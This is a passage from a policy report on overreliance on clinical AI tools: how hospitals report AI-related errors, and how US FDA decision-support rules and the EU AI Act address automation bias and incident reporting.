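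According to Babel, most of the TruDi reports concerned wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were. A surgeon who trusted such a display would have accepted a wrong output, perhaps with no quick way to check it. Reports may have risen because surgeons used the system more often or became more willing to report problems, so the rise doesn't prove that the AI caused the errors. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

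Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report events that cause no harm as well as those that do. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2026) counted 326,672 reports for 2025. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) had earlier reviewed a limited sample and found very few reports that named AI as a cause, though it gives no exact number. In some, AI had misread an image. In another, a new monitoring program sent staff so many notifications that they reportedly took longer to find an urgent result.

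Most of the reports in the sample described AI preventing or detecting a problem, such as finding something on a scan that a person had missed. This doesn't mean that AI prevents more errors than it causes. If AI finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, the disagreement draws attention to the mistake, but nobody has a reason to file a report if the radiologist agrees with an AI result that missed the fracture. The authority warns that when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, the error may not come to light until much later.

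It is also unclear what staff should report. Rebecca Jones, the authority's director of data science, asks in an interview with the Betsy Lehman Center whether it counts as an event when a clinician rejects an unsuitable AI recommendation. Hospitals would benefit from counting at least the cases where the advice was dangerous, because the next clinician might accept it.

ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, opened a national reporting channel for AI errors in August 2026. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety and risk. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The respondents may not be typical, but over a third were unsure in a group where many people's jobs involve looking for such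 problems.

### Voluntary reporting and the Duke-Margolis proposals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidance on medical AI, recommended that hospitals report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially. Hospitals would remove identifying details and report near misses, unsafe recommendations and performance failures, according to the National Law Review. They could use existing channels, such as Patient Safety Organizations, which collect and analyse reports from many hospitals, or contribute to the coalition's registry. Reporting is voluntary to avoid a new regulatory burden, according to the law firm Katten.

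Pooling reports helps most with rare faults. If a fault led to one recognised incident per hospital every five years, a single hospital might dismiss it as a fluke, but 100 hospitals would together see about 20 a year. For the pattern to be visible, hospitals must keep the product name and version in each report when they remove identifying details.

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a March white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy and Duke Health, make more detailed proposals:

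- Hospitals add an AI flag to their existing incident forms, and someone with AI expertise reviews the flagged reports.
- Each hospital keeps a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools and names the people accountable for each one.
- Hospitals share what they learn about risks and safety events.
- Policymakers consider safe harbors or other protection from liability for those who share such information.

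Duke Health's own framework includes such a flag. When a report is flagged, an AI reviewer, a member of the AI governance team and the people accountable for the tool join the usual investigation. In the methotrexate case, they would know where to look for the AI's output, but they would join only if the person filing the report knew or suspected that AI was involved.

A hospital could avoid relying on that person by having software compare every medication report with the usage log and add the flag. This would fix the fourth and fifth steps in the table. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the quality team could already look up the tool's alerts for each reported patient. The VA would first need a way to trace text from its chat tools.

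The form should also ask what the clinician did with the advice. Mui and colleagues say that a report should capture the action taken, but their list of 12 fields for clinicians has no separate field for it. Their five example cases describe the harm that could follow if a physician accepted the advice, but not whether any physician did. A database of such reports would contain many AI errors, but researchers could not tell how many were cases of overreliance.

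### User error or design failure

If the methotrexate case reached a review, the reviewers might disagree about the cause. Some would call it user error, because a physician should know that patients take methotrexate weekly for arthritis and should have checked before signing. Others would call it a design failure, because the records didn't give a schedule, the software recommended a dangerous one, and nothing stopped the order.

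The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they can examine the patient, open the record and refuse the advice. The maker of a general-purpose chat tool can't foresee every use, and if clinicians could blame the software for whatever they signed, they might check less. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Contracts often make the user responsible too. Ratwani says that EHR vendors typically have clauses that protect them from liability, and he sees something similar happening with AI.

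Ratwani objects that people are generally bad at watching for occasional errors, so a physician who reads every output is not a dependable safeguard. If most physicians would miss an error, retraining the one whose patient came to harm will do little to protect the next patient. Reviewers could check whether most would miss it by showing the same screen to 20 other physicians. If 15 accepted the daily dose, the hospital should change the tool or the workflow first. If only one did, the prescriber's knowledge or working conditions would deserve more attention.

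Mui and colleagues propose a review modelled on surgeons' morbidity and mortality conferences, in which colleagues discuss a bad outcome to learn from it. They reject the choice between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. Two of their remedies for the methotrexate case would protect patients whoever was at fault: an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

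Two reviewers who classified the five example cases agreed on every trigger, mechanism, effect on care and remedy. However, both were among the paper's authors, and no patient, vendor or lawyer had a stake in the result. Agreement would probably be harder to reach after a real injury.

Forcing reviewers to choose one cause also distorts the statistics. When a physician accepts a wrong output, the report will omit either the software's error or the physician's acceptance of it. In a 2019 case that Babic and colleagues describe, HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, gave a patient a false negative result, and the patient later needed urgent care. The company investigated and blamed an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues don't say whether the analyst introduced the error or failed to correct one that the software had made. They recommend independent investigation of serious injuries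 and deaths.

Clinicians who expect blame have good reason not to report incidents. ECRI (2026) ranks a failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its ten main patient safety concerns for the year, and a culture of blame eighth. The VA's plan could make this worse because it combines "penalties for inappropriate use" of AI tools with a request that staff report AI-related events. A physician who copied a wrong dose from VA GPT might not know whether a report would lead to a better tool or to a penalty. Someone who had used an unapproved chatbot would risk even more by reporting it.

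The VA could reduce this conflict by defining inappropriate use narrowly before it introduces the new category. It could promise not to punish staff who accept a wrong output from an approved tool and report it promptly, while keeping penalties for conduct such as hiding an error or repeatedly ignoring a restriction. Joyce and colleagues similarly suggest retraining users where necessary and removing access only for serious misuse.

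## What United States and European Union rules require

A hospital can choose its own warnings, audits and incident forms, but the law also gives developers and hospitals some duties. In the United States, many of these depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support out of that category. Under the statute, as published by govinfo, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

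1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the intent is not for them to rely primarily on it.

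Under the first condition, software that marks mammograms or polyps is a device, however clearly it shows the basis for its output. An LLM that reads notes and test results can fall outside the device rules if it meets all four conditions.

The fourth condition addresses overreliance through the purpose of the software, not the behaviour of its users. A developer can meet it by giving physicians a way to check recommendations, even if few physicians do so. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) raised a related problem soon after the law passed. Less experienced doctors stand to gain from software that contains experts' knowledge, but they are also likely to rely on it more heavily. They may be unable to review a recommendation that a specialist could assess.

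The US government can bring software back under the device rules if its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's advice, but the statute doesn't require it to find out how often they review it.

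### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. The FDA issued a revision on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with the current version on January 29. The table compares the 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026).

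| Subject | 2022 guidance | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More likely when time is short, and possibly when the software gives a single answer instead of a list | More likely when time is short; no mention of single answers |
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails the third and fourth conditions | Software fails the fourth condition |
| Single recommendation | Software fails the third condition and is a device | Software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
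| Risk score | Software fails the third condition | The FDA may leave some scores alone, such as long-term heart risk, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, with as much detail as suits the user |

The antibiotic assistant in the bladder infection example would have been a device under the 2022 guidance because it suggested only one drug, nitrofurantoin. Its developer might have avoided this by having it list three antibiotics. The FDA no longer intends to regulate some software of this kind, including a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The table applies both versions of the guidance to four possible designs of the assistant.

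| Design | 2022 guidance | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists three antibiotics and shows the basis for each | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests one antibiotic and shows the basis | Device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Suggests one antibiotic without showing the basis | Device | Device |
| Sounds an alarm when the infection may be turning into sepsis | Device | Device |

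Only the second design is regulated differently under the new policy. It is unclear when the policy applies to this design, because several antibiotics can treat a bladder infection and the FDA's example doesn't explain how a developer would establish that only one is appropriate. The policy also offers the least protection when the software is wrong that only one drug is appropriate. A physician shown only nitrofurantoin isn't told that another drug would be safer for a woman with failing kidneys.

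The fourth condition could still protect her. The FDA recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In one FDA example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether the record lacked any expected information. If the antibiotic assistant had never received last week's kidney result, a similar notice would have given the physician a reason to look for it. Two sentences in favour of nitrofurantoin would probably not meet the condition. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text, gives the example of a tool that ranks depression treatments but remains a device, partly because it doesn't identify the most relevant studies or the drugs' warnings.

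The FDA had some reason to drop its claim about single answers, since radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they saw a list. The law firm Sidley had also objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. These points suggest that a list is a poor safeguard, but they do not show that physicians check single recommendations well.

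### Reporting duties in the United States

If an AI tool is a medical device, US regulations (21 CFR Part 803) generally require its manufacturer to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the tool may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they recurred. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The rules cover events in which user error played a part, so a physician's acceptance of wrong advice doesn't remove the duty to report.

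Suppose nitrofurantoin seriously damages the woman's nerves. If the assistant is a device and a hospital treated her, the hospital must report the injury once it learns that the assistant may have contributed. Physicians' offices are exempt from this rule. If the assistant meets all four statutory conditions, the device reporting rule doesn't apply to anyone. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device requirements for certain single-recommendation tools. The January revision may therefore reduce the number of injury reports as well as reviews before sale.

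### What the AI Act requires

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, so the antibiotic assistant would probably be high-risk in Europe even if the FDA did not regulate it. Four articles of the Act are most relevant to overreliance.

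| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Developers must build systems that automatically record events, so that people can identify risks and monitor use | Whether the log shows what a clinician did with each output |
| 14, human oversight | Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output | How many errors those people should catch |
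| 26, deploying organisations | Hospitals must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | How much time clinicians get for checking |
| 73, serious incidents | Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities | How anyone finds an accepted error that nobody noticed |

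The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems' logs must show who verified each result, and in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can therefore prescribe a level of checking. In clinical decision support, it would be practical to log whether the physician accepted the advice, though not to require two signatures on every antibiotic order.

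A hospital's AI system could comply with Article 12 even if its logs omit the clinician's decision, but the hospital could not then use those logs to estimate overreliance. Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a cancer, it may go unnoticed until the next screening round, often two years later. By then, the hospital may have deleted the logs of what the AI displayed.

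Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes developers responsible for helping users remain aware of automation bias. A notice about the risk could be enough under a lenient reading. A stricter reading would require a design that helps users act on that awareness, such as by showing the patient's kidney result beside the AI's suggestion. The article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which supports the stricter reading, but it gives no test of effectiveness.

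For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Deaths and injuries fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient died. The regulation counts a user's error as an incident if the device's ergonomic features caused it, so a physician's error in accepting a wrong dose because of a confusing screen could qualify. It is less clear whether accepting a wrong but well-presented suggestion would qualify if the software had worked as its developer intended.

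Under Article 26 of the AI Act, hospitals too will have to report serious incidents. When they identify one, they must inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they believe that using the system as instructed may endanger patients, they must also suspend its use.

### The new dates and the pending amendment

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reports. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm CMS gives two new dates for when they will apply.

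| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems listed in Annex III of the Act | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The date for medical devices is therefore August 2, 2028. But Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital with such a tool should prepare for the earlier date, even if the tool is also a medical device.

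The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Developers and organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The EU's reasons were that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller businesses in particular. The change probably matters less for overreliance than it seems, since trained physicians still followed wrong advice in the Pakistani trial.

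A further amendment could remove most of the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's device laws to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal would move these laws from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them.

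The amendment was still pending in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), but the Council, which represents the member states, must also agree. During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted device law alone to cover medical AI, while the Council wanted the AI Act to keep applying alongside it. The trade association MedTech Europe reports that the Council prevailed, and the association sees the device revision as the next opportunity to change this. A hospital should plan for August 2028 but check the amendment's outcome before it spends much on compliance.

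Manufacturers argue that the move would not weaken protection. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. It argues that the software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate assessment of the AI would add paperwork without a meaningful safety check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticises an earlier attempt to make the same move through the Omnibus. It warns that medical AI would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap.

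The critics have the better argument on overreliance unless the revised device law includes an equivalent of Articles 14 and 26. Evidence that software detects cancer accurately doesn't show that pathologists notice when it fails. But MedTech Europe is right that two sets of paperwork would be wasteful if both required the same evidence.

### Whether regulators should measure checking

Both the US and EU rules rely on a person who can check the AI's output, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that this person must catch. Usability tests could measure that share, but the FDA's guidance mentions them only as something developers may need "in some cases". Regulators are willing to use numerical targets for software. For example, the FDA study of Bayesian Health's sepsis alert had a target for the share of cases that the alert flagged in time.

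Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. More changes may follow, as Makary said the agency was developing a new regulatory framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

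Many developers thought even the 2022 guidance went beyond the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the 2022 guidance's conditions had no basis in the statute and held back new tools. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the lawyer Brad Thompson objects to the rule on time-critical decisions because the statute doesn't mention them. Sidley argues that Congress cannot have considered automation bias disqualifying, because all decision support involves automation. This is a fair reading of what Congress exempted, but Congress also made the exemption depend on clinicians being able to review the advice, and a physician with two minutes to act may not be able to.

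A fixed standard could also be impractical, because how often clinicians catch errors depends on their training and workload, which developers do not control, as well as on the software. A developer required to ensure that physicians accepted less than 10% of the software's wrong advice might add so many warnings that they rejected good advice too.

The opposing argument is that clinicians' ability to check an output is weak evidence that they will, as the same trial illustrates. If a rule requires only that they have the opportunity to check, a developer can blame the clinician for a failure it could have predicted by testing the product on users.

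Regulators could require developers to measure overreliance and underreliance without setting a pass mark. A developer might give 40 physicians 20 cases each, with wrong advice in five. If the physicians accepted 60 of the 200 wrong recommendations and rejected 30 of the 600 right ones, the product's label would report overreliance of 30% and underreliance of 5%. The regulator or an independent laboratory should choose the errors, since a developer could pick obvious ones. Hospitals could then compare products and use their own audits to see whether their staff did better or worse than the physicians in the test.

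In the United States, the FDA could recommend such a test as evidence that software meets the fourth condition, but developers would probably object that the statute concerns intent. The EU has an easier route because the technical standards for the AI Act are late, and their drafters could still include such a test under Article 14.
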